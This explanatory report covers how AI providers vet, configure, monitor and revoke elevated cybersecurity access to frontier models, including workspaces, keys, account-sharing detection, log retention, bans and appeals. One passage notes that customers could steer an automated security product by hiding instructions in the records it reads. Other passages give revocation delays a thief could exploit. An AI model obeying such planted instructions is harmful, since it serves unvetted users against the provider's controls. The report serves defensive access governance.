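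When Anthropic filed to sell shares on October 26, it estimated that customers it had found breaking its rules had provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). 袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese-language history of the company's bans, puts that revenue at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The estimate covers every kind of violation, so resale accounts for only part of it.

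Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth and that some users might return through replacement accounts. A provider earns money from a reseller until it bans the account, so it has a financial reason not to search thoroughly for resellers. Anthropic says it expanded its detection in August and September and expects the share to fall.

### When an approved firm has customers of its own

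An honest security firm can also use its access on behalf of people the provider never vetted. By default, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allows this for elevated access. OpenAI rules out security services sold to others and product features that pass other people's requests through Daybreak. Anthropic defines internal use as security work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure, and includes bug bounty research if the organization does it independently and not for a client.

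Anthropic accepts proof of client work when a penetration testing firm applies for Red Team Access, but approval doesn't by itself let the firm use Claude for clients. The firm has to apply again for each service or product it sells. In each application, it explains how the service works, who operates the model and what customers receive, and names a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves customers without this second approval can lose its place in the program.

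In a managed service, only the firm's staff use Claude. They review its output, which keeps decisions with people who answer to a company Anthropic has vetted. If a client asks for a test of a patient portal, an analyst can ask who owns it and refuse if the client can't show permission. If Claude writes a working exploit to confirm a flaw, the analyst can leave the code out of the report and tell the client how to fix the flaw.

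The analyst has to examine each result carefully, though. An analyst who approves 400 results in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each, and at that speed the client effectively has direct access to the model.

Anthropic also accepts applications for "constrained products", which customers use without directing the model or seeing its raw output. Such a product might read a company's login records every night and return a list of suspicious ones. No employee has to review each list, so Anthropic relies on the product's design to stop customers from steering the model. A customer might still steer it by hiding instructions in the records. Anthropic accepts these products only for Defense Access, which limits what a customer could gain, and only with data retention, which leaves evidence of the attempt.

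Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for "unconstrained" products, meaning those that let customers prompt the model. A firm that offered one with elevated access would, like a transfer station, pass along requests from people Anthropic has never checked. Even an honest firm might not know what its customers wanted an exploit for.

Anthropic also lets customers who use Claude through some outside platforms link their accounts to Anthropic and apply for Defense Access or Red Team Access themselves. The platform still carries their requests to Claude, but Anthropic decides whether to trust the customer.

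### Named users and seat limits

Anthropic's limits on approved users reduce the number of people who could share access. If Specialized Access's limit of 25 users had applied to each of the roughly 50 Glasswing organizations, at most about 1,250 of their people could have used Mythos. That is fewer than the thousands Lindner guessed, though the limit would have had to cover contractors too.

Named accounts also make sharing easier to notice, because an administrator can ask why someone on vacation sent 300 requests. But the limit on accounts doesn't control how many people use each one. A firm with 90 testers and 75 seats has a reason to share logins. A provider can reduce that temptation by raising the limit for a firm that can show it needs more seats.

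### Signs of sharing, and false alarms

Two people sharing an account may use it in two cities at once or for 20 hours a day. Checking for these patterns could have helped in the Mythos case even if every request was harmless. But honest users can produce the same patterns. A VPN can make an analyst appear to be in another country, and an AI agent can work through the night.

When few users share access, most of the users flagged will be honest, even if the detector is good. Suppose a program has 10,000 approved users and 50 of them share their access. A detector that catches 90% of the sharers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag 45 sharers and 199 honest users. If the provider banned everyone flagged, more than four out of five bans would be mistakes, and some would lock out security teams while they were responding to an attack.

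The available figures on mistaken bans are hard to interpret. 袁 reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals amount to about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. Many people who were banned by mistake may not have appealed. Users in China have shared templates for appeal letters since 2024, so some successful appeals may have come from people who had broken the rules. The figures also cover mostly ordinary accounts, and the error rate for elevated access could be quite different.

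For elevated access, it makes more sense to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions. The provider could first require a new login with the security key, which would stop many thieves. If the odd pattern continued, the provider could ask the customer's administrator for an explanation and restrict the account if none came. It might reasonably act faster when the requests are dangerous.

### Keeping logs of confidential work

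A provider can't compare this week's requests with last month's if it deletes each one after answering it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen business credentials are hard to detect without monitoring. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day data retention with Claude Fable 5, effective June 9, 2026. It was already keeping consumers' conversations, and says the policy changed things only for organizations with agreements under which it kept none of their data.

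Many of those organizations objected. Banks, law firms and drug companies handle material that only certain people may see, such as a client's legal advice or reports on a drug's safety. If another company stores their data, they may also have to notify every customer and change contracts. In security work, the log of a penetration test may describe vulnerabilities the client hasn't fixed, so anyone who stole 30 days of such logs would have a list of targets.

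In September, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer keeps the logs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems scan them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. The alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find staff to handle the alerts.

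Alerting the customer should work well against theft, because a bank wants to know if someone has stolen an analyst's login and can best confirm it. It should also help with an employee who secretly sells access. It is much less useful if the firm itself is the reseller, since the alerts would go to the people breaking the rules. It is also unclear from Anthropic's announcement how well the system could link accounts belonging to different customers, which is how Anthropic uncovered the copying campaigns.

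OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the requests or answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI can therefore learn of a problem that a dishonest customer would rather hide. But a signal without the requests is weak evidence for cutting off a customer, so OpenAI may still have to ask the customer to show what its users were doing. Either a reseller or an honest law firm could refuse by saying the work is confidential.

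## Why does an approval sometimes fail to reach the right workspace?

A provider can approve a company and still refuse its engineers' requests. Reviewers approve the company, but the provider's servers check for that approval under a particular organization, workspace, project or role, and an engineer's request may arrive under a different one.

### One company, several organizations

OpenAI keeps a bank's ChatGPT workspace and API organization separate, though the bank's head of security may think of the bank as one customer. An administrator of one isn't automatically an administrator of the other. A company can sync its staff directory to add people to ChatGPT workspaces automatically, but the sync doesn't add them to API organizations. A new penetration tester might have access to the bank's ChatGPT workspace on her first morning and still be waiting for someone to invite her to the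 API organization.

The word "workspace" also causes some confusion because OpenAI and Anthropic use it differently. A ChatGPT workspace is separate from OpenAI's API organization, while a Claude Console workspace is a subdivision of an organization, much like an OpenAI project. An administrator who uses both providers can easily look for a setting in the wrong place.

Companies can also end up with organizations they didn't plan to have. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that signing up through Amazon's cloud creates an Anthropic organization separate from any the company already has, and that existing API keys and workspaces don't carry over. Employees may create organizations too. Anthropic's *Set up single sign-on (SSO)* describes a setting that stops them from using company email addresses to do this, but the company must first prove it owns the email domain.

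An Anthropic approval covers only the organization that applied. In mid-2026, Anthropic told customers who were still getting blocked to compare the organization ID in their approval email with the one they were using, because a team's approval wouldn't cover an engineer working in her personal workspace. A company that applied from the wrong organization has to apply again from the right one or ask its account team for help.

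### Five conditions that must all hold

A request gets elevated access only if five conditions are true together:

eligible organization AND grant switched on AND membership AND matching credential AND covered model

| Condition | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The organization is eligible | It has approval for Daybreak Blue or Red | It has a grant for one of the three tiers |
| The grant is switched on in the right place | An owner has turned it on for a ChatGPT role or an API project | An administrator has attached it to a Console workspace or an Enterprise role |
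| The user or program belongs there | The person has that role, or the program may use that project | The person or service account is in that workspace, or the person has that role |
| The credential matches | The login opens that workspace, or the key comes from that project | The login, key or token works in that workspace or organization |
| The model is covered | The tier reduces refusals on that model | The model is one of those in the program, such as Claude Opus 5.5 |

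Suppose an administrator has a 97% chance of getting each condition right (an invented figure). The chance of getting all five right is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so roughly one setup in seven would fail.

Suppose a bank has approval for Daybreak Blue. An owner of its API organization turns Blue on for a project called "vuln-triage", and one of the bank's security engineers belongs to that project. Her script uses GPT-6 Sol to check whether reported vulnerabilities are real, which is the kind of work Blue is for. But she wrote the script when the bank had only its default project, and it still uses a key from the default project.

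The bank is eligible, the project has Blue turned on, she is a member of that project, and Blue covers GPT-6 Sol. But OpenAI applies the settings of the project her key belongs to. Her key belongs to the default project, which can't have Blue turned on, so the model refuses to help her.

She can't tell from the refusal what went wrong. OpenAI warns that a refusal could mean a setup mistake, an old credential or a policy limit, and even customers with a correct setup get some refusals. OpenAI suggests testing access with a harmless request, such as a request to summarize a security checklist. That request might also succeed with the wrong key, because GPT-6 Sol can answer harmless questions under its standard safeguards. She would learn more by checking which project the key came from.

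Once she knows, she can fix the problem in minutes by creating a key in "vuln-triage" and putting it in the script. The provider could have saved her the search by telling her in the error message that Blue was off in her project. But that detail would also help a thief testing stolen keys, so a provider might prefer to show it only to the customer's administrators.

### OpenAI's two sets of controls

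An owner has to turn on Daybreak separately for chat and for the API. For chat, the owner makes sure Daybreak is off in the workspace's default settings and then turns it on for a particular role, such as "penetration tester". For the API, the owner has to choose a named project, since the default project isn't eligible.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can use either kind of access. If the engineer signs in with her ChatGPT account, her access depends on her role in the workspace, and she also has to turn on a Daybreak switch in Codex before making a request. If she signs in with an API key, her access depends on the key's project. So she could have elevated access with one login but not the other, even on the same laptop.

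Changes take about 10 minutes to reach a ChatGPT workspace and up to about 15 to reach an API project. An engineer who tries again after two minutes may get another refusal, and the owner may then change a setting that was already correct. The API's list of models can also be misleading, because OpenAI says some Daybreak models may not appear there even when a customer can use them.

A working setup can also break after a model upgrade. With earlier models, an API request that didn't name a Daybreak tier got the highest one available, but OpenAI ended this with GPT-6.1 Terra. An approved team that changes only the model name in its script could start getting refusals. But the new rule is safer, because a program no longer gets elevated access when its developer forgets to choose a tier.

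### Anthropic's workspaces and roles

Anthropic issues a grant to an organization, and an administrator then attaches it to a Console workspace. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, only administrators and owners can see the grants, so an engineer who gets a refusal can't check them herself. The Console shows the administrator which requirement a workspace fails to meet.

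Some of Anthropic's error codes narrow down the possible causes. A 401 error can mean that the engineer's login or token has expired, or that her credential is for another workspace. A 404 error for the model can mean that she mistyped its name or that her request went to the default workspace.

Every Anthropic organization has a default workspace, which nobody can rename or delete, according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*. Anthropic doesn't allow cyber grants there, and like OpenAI, it doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that old scripts and customer products often run in the default workspace because nobody moved them, and turning on elevated access there might give it to all of them. Having to set up another workspace makes the administrator think about who should be in it.

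Even with separate workspaces, Anthropic automatically gives organization administrators access to all of them, while other users need someone to add them. This is probably why every administrator takes a seat in the higher tiers. If a company has 20 administrators who don't do testing, only five of its 25 Specialized Access seats are left for testers. Having fewer administrators would free more seats and also make the company safer.

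On the Enterprise plan, elevated access can be granted only to custom roles. An engineer who still has one of Anthropic's built-in roles doesn't get it, even if her company has approval. This problem doesn't occur on Team plans because every user gets access automatically.

### When the grant reaches too many people

The five conditions keep people out only if the administrator sets them narrowly. If a bank gives its "penetration tester" role to a group containing the whole technology department, the membership condition excludes almost nobody.

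A project can also be too broad. Suppose a developer puts the bank's customer-service chatbot in "vuln-triage" because the project already has a budget. If the chatbot's requests use Blue, anyone who opens the bank's website can send prompts to a model with fewer safeguards. Both providers forbid customer-facing use without separate approval, but the developer can still copy the key.

Anthropic tells Console customers to keep their own customers' traffic in a workspace without the grant. A company on a Team plan can't separate traffic this way, so it shouldn't use an approved organization to serve customers until Anthropic has approved the service.

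Some workspaces also gain members automatically. When a member first signs in to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a Console account, Anthropic creates a Claude Code workspace and adds that person to it. If an administrator attached a grant to that workspace, developers might get elevated access just by signing in.

Access that is too broad can last longer than access that is too narrow, because an engineer who is refused access will complain that afternoon, while a marketing employee with unnecessary access may never notice it. Complaints also push administrators to make groups larger. To find access that is too broad, an administrator could ask a few people who shouldn't have it to check whether they do. In Codex, for example, users can see their Daybreak status on the settings page.

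### What cloud customers do

Cloud administrators try to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires. Many companies also keep test systems and live systems in separate AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects, so that someone who breaks into the test system doesn't automatically control the live one. Anthropic similarly advises companies with more than one tier to keep each grant in its own workspace, role or cloud account.

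Customers who use Claude through AWS can write more detailed rules by tagging a Claude workspace and making permissions depend on the tag. A bank could tag a workspace "red-team" and allow only its testers' role to use workspaces with that tag. But anyone who can change the tags could change who has access, so the bank would also have to restrict who can change them.

An AWS account is usually a stronger boundary than an Anthropic workspace, because an administrator of one account doesn't normally control another. A company worried about its own administrators might therefore want a separate Anthropic organization for its most sensitive testing, despite the extra work.

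Cloud projects are easier to move than AI approvals. Google Cloud lets a customer move a project to another organization, for instance after an acquisition. If a bank bought a security firm that had Red Team Access, the bank would have to apply separately to get that access for its own Anthropic organization.

### Linking an account at another company

When a customer uses Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic has to know which cloud account its approval covers. An AWS account number identifies an account but doesn't show who controls it. If Anthropic accepted the number alone, a customer who mistyped one digit might give a stranger elevated access.

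Anthropic therefore asks the customer to make a change inside the account:

- On AWS, the customer enters the account number and creates a verification role in the account.
- On Google Cloud, the customer enters the project ID and runs a command that Anthropic supplies.
- On Microsoft Azure, the customer enters the subscription and directory IDs, deploys a Claude model and then runs Anthropic's commands.

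Anthropic then checks that the change worked. If it did, that is good evidence that the applicant has administrative control of the account, although an intruder with the same control could also make the change. It doesn't show which company owns the account, so Anthropic still needs the separate business check.

After linking accounts, the customer must still turn on elevated access for each one. Google Cloud's Agent Platform takes the most work, since the customer must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and location in every project. A company with three projects, each using two models in two locations, would have to turn on 12 data-sharing settings.

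Cloud services also differ in which company handles the requests. With Claude Platform on AWS, AWS checks the caller's credential and forwards a signed identity token to Anthropic, which runs the model and processes the prompts. AWS (2026) tells customers that this processing happens outside its security boundary. With Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the service and processes the prompts itself. Some customers in regulated industries need this because they want AWS alone to handle their data.

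Bedrock customers can join Anthropic's cyber program only if they have an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flagged requests. Anthropic plans to admit other Bedrock customers through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which doesn't require Anthropic employees to review the flags.

Coding tools built on Claude add another set of records. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* explains that customers of Cursor, an AI code editor, apply to Anthropic through an "Organization Group" and then turn on the cyber option for that group's members. Cursor also has directory groups and billing groups, but neither contains the cyber settings. Cursor checks for Anthropic's decision every two hours.

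In this arrangement, the customer chooses the group's members and Cursor applies that choice, so Anthropic appears to depend on both to send it requests from the right people. The group also limits how much privacy is lost. Cursor can't promise that nobody will keep the data when an engineer uses a model with reduced cyber safeguards, but the usual privacy settings still apply to other models and to the rest of the company.

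### Separate organizations or separate projects

In June 2026, OpenAI told customers to use an organization or workspace reserved for internal security work. A company whose API organization also served its own customers needed a separate one for its security team. By August, OpenAI had added controls for individual projects. Where those controls are available, a company can now use an approved internal project instead of a separate API organization. OpenAI's *Daybreak* help collection includes a guide to moving access into the main organization.

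HashiCorp, which makes the cloud management tool Terraform, has given its customers similar advice. In *Migrate Terraform Enterprise organizations to projects*, Mefford and Weigand recommend replacing several organizations with projects inside a single organization, because this reduces administrative work and allows more control over roles within each project.

If the security team has a separate organization, a mistake in the customer-facing one can't expose the team's access. But the company then has to maintain a second list of members and a second set of keys. If it uses single sign-on with Anthropic, it may also want a separate staff group for each organization, and each additional list makes an error more likely.

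Project controls remove much of that work, but they put the security team's project in the same organization as the chatbot. One wrong setting can then give the chatbot elevated access. OpenAI reduces the risk by letting only organization owners change the setting, so a security lead who needs a new project during an attack may first have to find an owner in another department. Appointing more owners would shorten that delay but give more people control over every project.

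A dedicated project seems better for most companies because it keeps access narrow without a second organization to maintain. A company with hundreds of customer-facing projects and many owners has a stronger reason to keep its security work in a separate organization.

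## How is trust withdrawn, and how quickly?

A dedicated project also lets a company switch off elevated access without disrupting its other projects. If a bank discovers that a contractor is using a restricted model to probe a competitor's website, it can delete his API key, end his login session, remove his account or turn off elevated access for the whole project. The AI company can go further and withdraw the bank's approval. These are all forms of revocation, or withdrawing access so that the provider refuses later requests, but they affect different people.

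| Action | What it stops | What it leaves running | Who else it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an API key | Requests that use the key | Other keys, and the account of whoever misused this one | Everyone whose programs used the same key |
| End a login session | Requests from that session | The password or passkey, so a thief who has it can log in again | Only the user, who has to log in again |
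| Remove a security key from an account | New logins with that key | Usually, sessions that are already open | The owner, who may lose Daybreak approval if no other qualifying key remains |
| Remove a person from the organization | Their logins and, at Anthropic, their personal API keys | Shared keys they may have copied | Colleagues whose programs relied on their personal keys |
| Turn off a workspace's grant | Elevated access for everyone in the workspace | Ordinary access, and other workspaces with a grant | All the workspace's members |
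| Withdraw the organization's approval | Elevated access throughout the organization | The people, who may apply again through another organization | Every approved user, including those who did nothing wrong |

The bank wants to take the smallest step that stops the contractor, but on the first evening it may not know which step that is. If it deletes his key, he may be able to create another. Even removing his account would leave him with access if he had copied a colleague's key. The bank could turn off the project's elevated access that evening and restore it after replacing the keys. Its penetration testers would lose a night's work, but that is probably better than choosing a step that leaves the contractor with access.

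### Why a deleted key can keep working

A large provider checks credentials on servers around the world, and a deletion takes time to reach them all. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* explains that its servers also keep temporary copies of older settings to save time, so a change may not take effect until those copies expire. AWS tells customers to confirm that a change has spread before relying on it.

*Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026), a study for the security company Aikido, measured how long deleted keys continued to work. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys worked for a median of about 16 minutes after deletion, with a range of nearly eight to nearly 23 minutes. Within a trial, some requests succeeded while others failed, because the deletion reached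 some servers before others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another.

Google told users on its website that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests". It first closed Leon's report without planning a fix, then reopened it in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Google's size doesn't seem to make the delay unavoidable, because Leon found that its service account keys stopped working in about five seconds and its newer Gemini keys in about a minute. Even a few seconds can matter. Another researcher had found that a deleted AWS key could still create new credentials for four seconds.

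Withdrawing elevated access has a separate delay. An owner who turns off Daybreak for an API project after a suspected theft should assume that the thief can keep using it for another 15 minutes.

### Ending sessions that are already open

Changing a stolen password doesn't necessarily end a session that the thief has already opened. AWS lets an administrator deny every session that began before a chosen time. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, each temporary credential carries the time at which AWS issued it. When the administrator clicks a button, AWS adds a rule to the role that refuses any credential issued before a cutoff time. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that start while the rule is still spreading.

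Revoking a role's sessions by issue time affects everyone who uses the role, so honest users have to log in again and may lose unsaved work. It doesn't affect long-lived keys, because requests signed with those keys carry no issue time. It doesn't stop a thief who can start a new session either, so the administrator also has to block the thief's login.

If the company recorded who started each session, it can cut off one person without affecting others who have the same role. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* shows a rule that denies only sessions belonging to a particular email address. AWS stores this address when the session starts and doesn't let the user change it later. A company whose analysts share one unnamed login has to cut them all off.

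AI companies offer a simpler version for their chat products. A ChatGPT user can log out of all devices in one step, though OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* says this may take up to 30 minutes. Claude has a similar option. According to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?*, a Claude web session lasts 28 days and any activity renews it. A thief who used a stolen session once a week could therefore keep it going until somebody ended it.

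### When an employee leaves

Most large companies keep their staff in a central directory, and disabling someone there should cut off their other accounts too. How soon this happens depends on what the person was using. AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center* gives the times for its single sign-on service. If an administrator disables an analyst at 5 p.m., she can't sign in again. Applications she already has open stop within 30 minutes. But if she has a session inside one of the company's AWS accounts, it can continue for up to 12 hours, or until 5 a.m. If the company uses another firm's directory, the change has to reach AWS before any of this happens.

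AWS designed the long sessions so that overnight jobs wouldn't stop unexpectedly, which is reasonable for most people who resign. For someone dangerous, AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* gives a longer procedure:

1. Add the person to a rule that denies all their actions.
2. Remove the permissions they hold directly or through groups.
3. Disable them in the company's outside directory, if it has one.
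4. End their session in the sign-in portal.
5. Disable their AWS user record.
6. Keep the deny rule for at least 12 hours, because an open session would otherwise start working again.

An administrator who disables the user record before ending the session can't end the session from the console without re-enabling the dangerous person's account. AWS recommends automating most of these steps, which seems wise because people often have to do them in a hurry.

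Removing someone from a directory doesn't disable keys that don't belong to them. When a company removes a departing employee from its Anthropic organization, the employee's personal keys stop working, according to Anthropic's *Admin API*, but workspace keys keep working, and so do service account keys, even those the employee created. This keeps a hospital's scanner running after the engineer who built it resigns. But if she copied the key before she left, she can keep using it, so the hospital has to replace every shared key she could have seen.

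A case from Washington shows how much damage one missed account can allow. On February 18, 2025, a company that hosted data for US government agencies fired twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, during an online meeting. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., roughly when it fired him, and he tried to log in five minutes later but failed. Muneeb's account still worked. Prosecutors allege that he deleted about 96 government databases between 4:56 and 5:52, or about one every 35 seconds.

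In May 2026, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy and two other crimes, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The case suggests that a company can have a working procedure and still apply it to only one of the two people it fires, though it doesn't show how often former employees keep their access. The indictment also alleges that Muneeb copied about 1,805 files from his work laptop to a USB drive that evening. Those files were already on the laptop, so disabling his account sooner might not have protected them.

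### How long a thief can use stolen access

The time that a thief can use a stolen credential has three parts:

exposure = time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect

If the thief can't renew the credential, exposure ends no later than the credential's expiry. Suppose a company takes 30 days to notice a theft and another day to decide what to do, and deleting a key takes effect in 16 minutes, the median in Leon's trials.

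| What the thief has | How long it works |
|---|---|
| A permanent API key | 31 days and 16 minutes |
| A key that expires after seven days | At most seven days, and 3.5 on average if the theft happens at a random time |
| A token that expires after one hour | At most one hour, and 30 minutes on average |
| Control of the identity that renews the one-hour token | 31 days, plus up to an hour for the last token |

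For the permanent key, the 16-minute delay is less than 0.04% of the total, so a company that still uses such keys should put most of its effort into noticing thefts sooner. METR's attacker had three weeks and used $600,000 of model access, and a technical delay of a few minutes would have made no real difference to that amount.

The delay matters much more when detection is fast. If an automatic alarm reports the theft after two minutes and an engineer responds three minutes later, a 16-minute delay makes up about three quarters of the 21-minute exposure.

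Short-lived tokens help only if the thief can't get new ones. An attacker who controls the scanner's server can keep renewing the token, so the exposure is again about a month. Seven-day keys have the same weakness if malware stays on the machine and copies each replacement.

To cut this attacker off, the customer can archive the federation rule that lets the server get tokens. According to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*, this stops new tokens immediately, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire. The attacker could therefore keep access for at most another hour with the default token lifetime, or almost another day if the customer chose a 24-hour lifetime.

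How long the company takes to decide also depends on what it can switch off. An engineer may disable one scanner's service account at 3 a.m. on weak evidence, because the worst result is a missed scan. If she can only cut off the whole hospital, she will probably wake her manager, who may want to call a lawyer first. This is a good reason to give each program its own identity, even if nobody looks at the logs.

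### Who else loses access

People sometimes lose access because of a colleague's administrative mistake. A company with Red Team Access might have 70 testers and five administrators, filling the 75 seats Anthropic allows it. If it appoints a sixth administrator to handle billing, it exceeds the limit, and all 70 testers lose elevated access in every workspace, perhaps during an urgent test.

Once somebody works out the cause, the company can fix this quickly by removing one person. The rule also gives the company a strong reason to count carefully. But an intruder with administrator rights could add people to disable the security team's tools. Anthropic could avoid both problems by denying elevated access to the 76th person without changing anyone else's access.

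A provider that can't tell users apart may have to cut everyone off, as Anthropic did with two models after the June 2026 order on foreign nationals. When nobody suspects misuse, the authority can give notice. The Commerce Department gave chip factories in China 120 days' notice before they lost their Validated End-User status. Notice would help a customer whose certificate has lapsed or whose laptops don't meet a new rule, though it would make no sense for a thief.

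### The loss of Daybreak Blue access in August 2026

On August 19, 2026, several individual Daybreak Blue members wrote on OpenAI's forum that their access had disappeared. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, some said they had received no warning and that OpenAI's website now prompted them to restart verification. One had completed verification eight days earlier.

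OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again, and said it had emailed them instructions. On its help page, OpenAI later described the problem as an error in its verification process and apologized. It asked the affected members to reapply under its current requirements rather than restoring their approvals, and warned that it might not approve them.

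Only the members' own accounts describe what happened next. Several wrote that the new verification failed or wouldn't start, and two wrote that it closed permanently after three attempts. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a member who had used the program for more than a month wrote that OpenAI's support staff confirmed the fault and advised reapplying. The new check then found the member ineligible, and support said it could not restore the earlier result. People who got their access back had less reason to post, so the thread can't show how common these refusals were.

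OpenAI may have had a good reason for checking everyone again, since restoring every approval would also have restored any that the fault had let through without a proper check. But members who had done nothing wrong had to be checked again because of OpenAI's mistake. Since Blue gives little help with the most dangerous requests, I think OpenAI could have left members' access on for a few weeks while it repeated the checks, and suspended only those whose records looked suspicious.

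### Coming back under another name

A banned user can open another account, so to keep out someone who used a model to attack a hospital, the provider has to recognize them when they return with a new email address and payment card. If the banned customer is a company, the provider has to recognize its owner, who may return with a new company. Anthropic's standard business verification doesn't include the owner, so the owner of a banned company might regain access through another one.

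Recognizing a banned person requires keeping some identifying information about them, and every option has flaws. A passport number changes with each renewal. Different people can share a name and date of birth, and the same name can have several English spellings. Faces change slowly, so face data is the most useful to keep and also the most harmful to lose in a breach.

Face matching also produces errors. If a system wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, and the provider compares each new applicant with 5,000 banned faces, about 5% of honest applicants would match somebody on the list. The provider should therefore have a person review each match before refusing anyone.

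The provider can reduce the risk by storing less identity data. It can use a secret key to turn each passport number into a code, store only that code rather than an image of the passport, and recognize the number later by repeating the calculation when someone applies. A hacker who stole the codes without the key could not work out the passport numbers. The provider could also delete the identity data of members who leave in good standing, although a limit of one account per person requires some record of everyone who has verified.

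A record helps only if somebody checks it. The Akhter brothers both pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into computers, including a government computer. In 2023 and 2024, they got jobs at the company that hosted the government databases. The company fired them when it discovered Sohaib's conviction, after he had worked there for almost 11 months. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it kept a list of banned customers but didn't check new applicants against it.

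Not every ban should be permanent. Someone who shared a login at 22 may be a trustworthy security engineer at 32. A provider could ban people for two years for careless sharing and for much longer for an attack, and delete their identity data when the ban ends. An end date would also give banned people a reason to wait instead of paying someone else to pass the identity check for them.

### Mistakes and appeals

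A system that withdraws access quickly will sometimes act on a false alarm, so it needs a good way to reverse mistakes. Anthropic says it may "review, narrow, or withdraw" a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing access could be a useful first step. If a testing firm's requests look suspicious, Anthropic could move the firm from Red Team Access to Defense Access while asking questions, and the firm could still investigate attacks on its own network.

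A rejected applicant can often reapply, but may fail again for the same reason. An appeal differs because someone who didn't make the original decision reviews the evidence and can restore access. OpenAI's support staff can't do this for Daybreak verification.

Providers have a reason to limit what they tell rejected applicants, because fraudsters who learned which signal exposed them could fix it and try again. But a provider can often reveal the general problem safely. When a member's plan or security settings no longer qualify, OpenAI's notice identifies the requirement. OpenAI could also say when a photograph is blurred or a name doesn't match, without revealing how it detects forged documents.

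Appeals are also a reason to delay deleting data. If Persona erased an applicant's passport image immediately, nobody could later check whether the software had misread it. Keeping the image for 30 days after a refusal would leave time for an appeal without storing it for years. A banned customer might want the provider to delete their data at once, but that would also delete the evidence that could clear them.

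### Answers already given

Revocation affects only later requests. If an analyst gets a working exploit at 2 p.m. and the provider withdraws her access at 3, she still has the exploit. Deleting her chat history wouldn't help, because she may have copied the code to her own computer or sent it to someone else.

Even a short exposure can do serious damage. A thief who sends a request every ten seconds can get 360 answers from a one-hour token. The provider could limit the damage by allowing each account only a few of the most dangerous requests per hour, which would barely slow a human tester but would greatly restrict a thief using a script.

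After revoking access, the provider can still check its logs to see what the thief received. If they show a working exploit for a hospital's patient portal, the provider can warn the hospital and the software's maker, who may be able to fix the flaw before anyone uses it. If the provider agreed not to keep that customer's requests, it may not know whom to warn.
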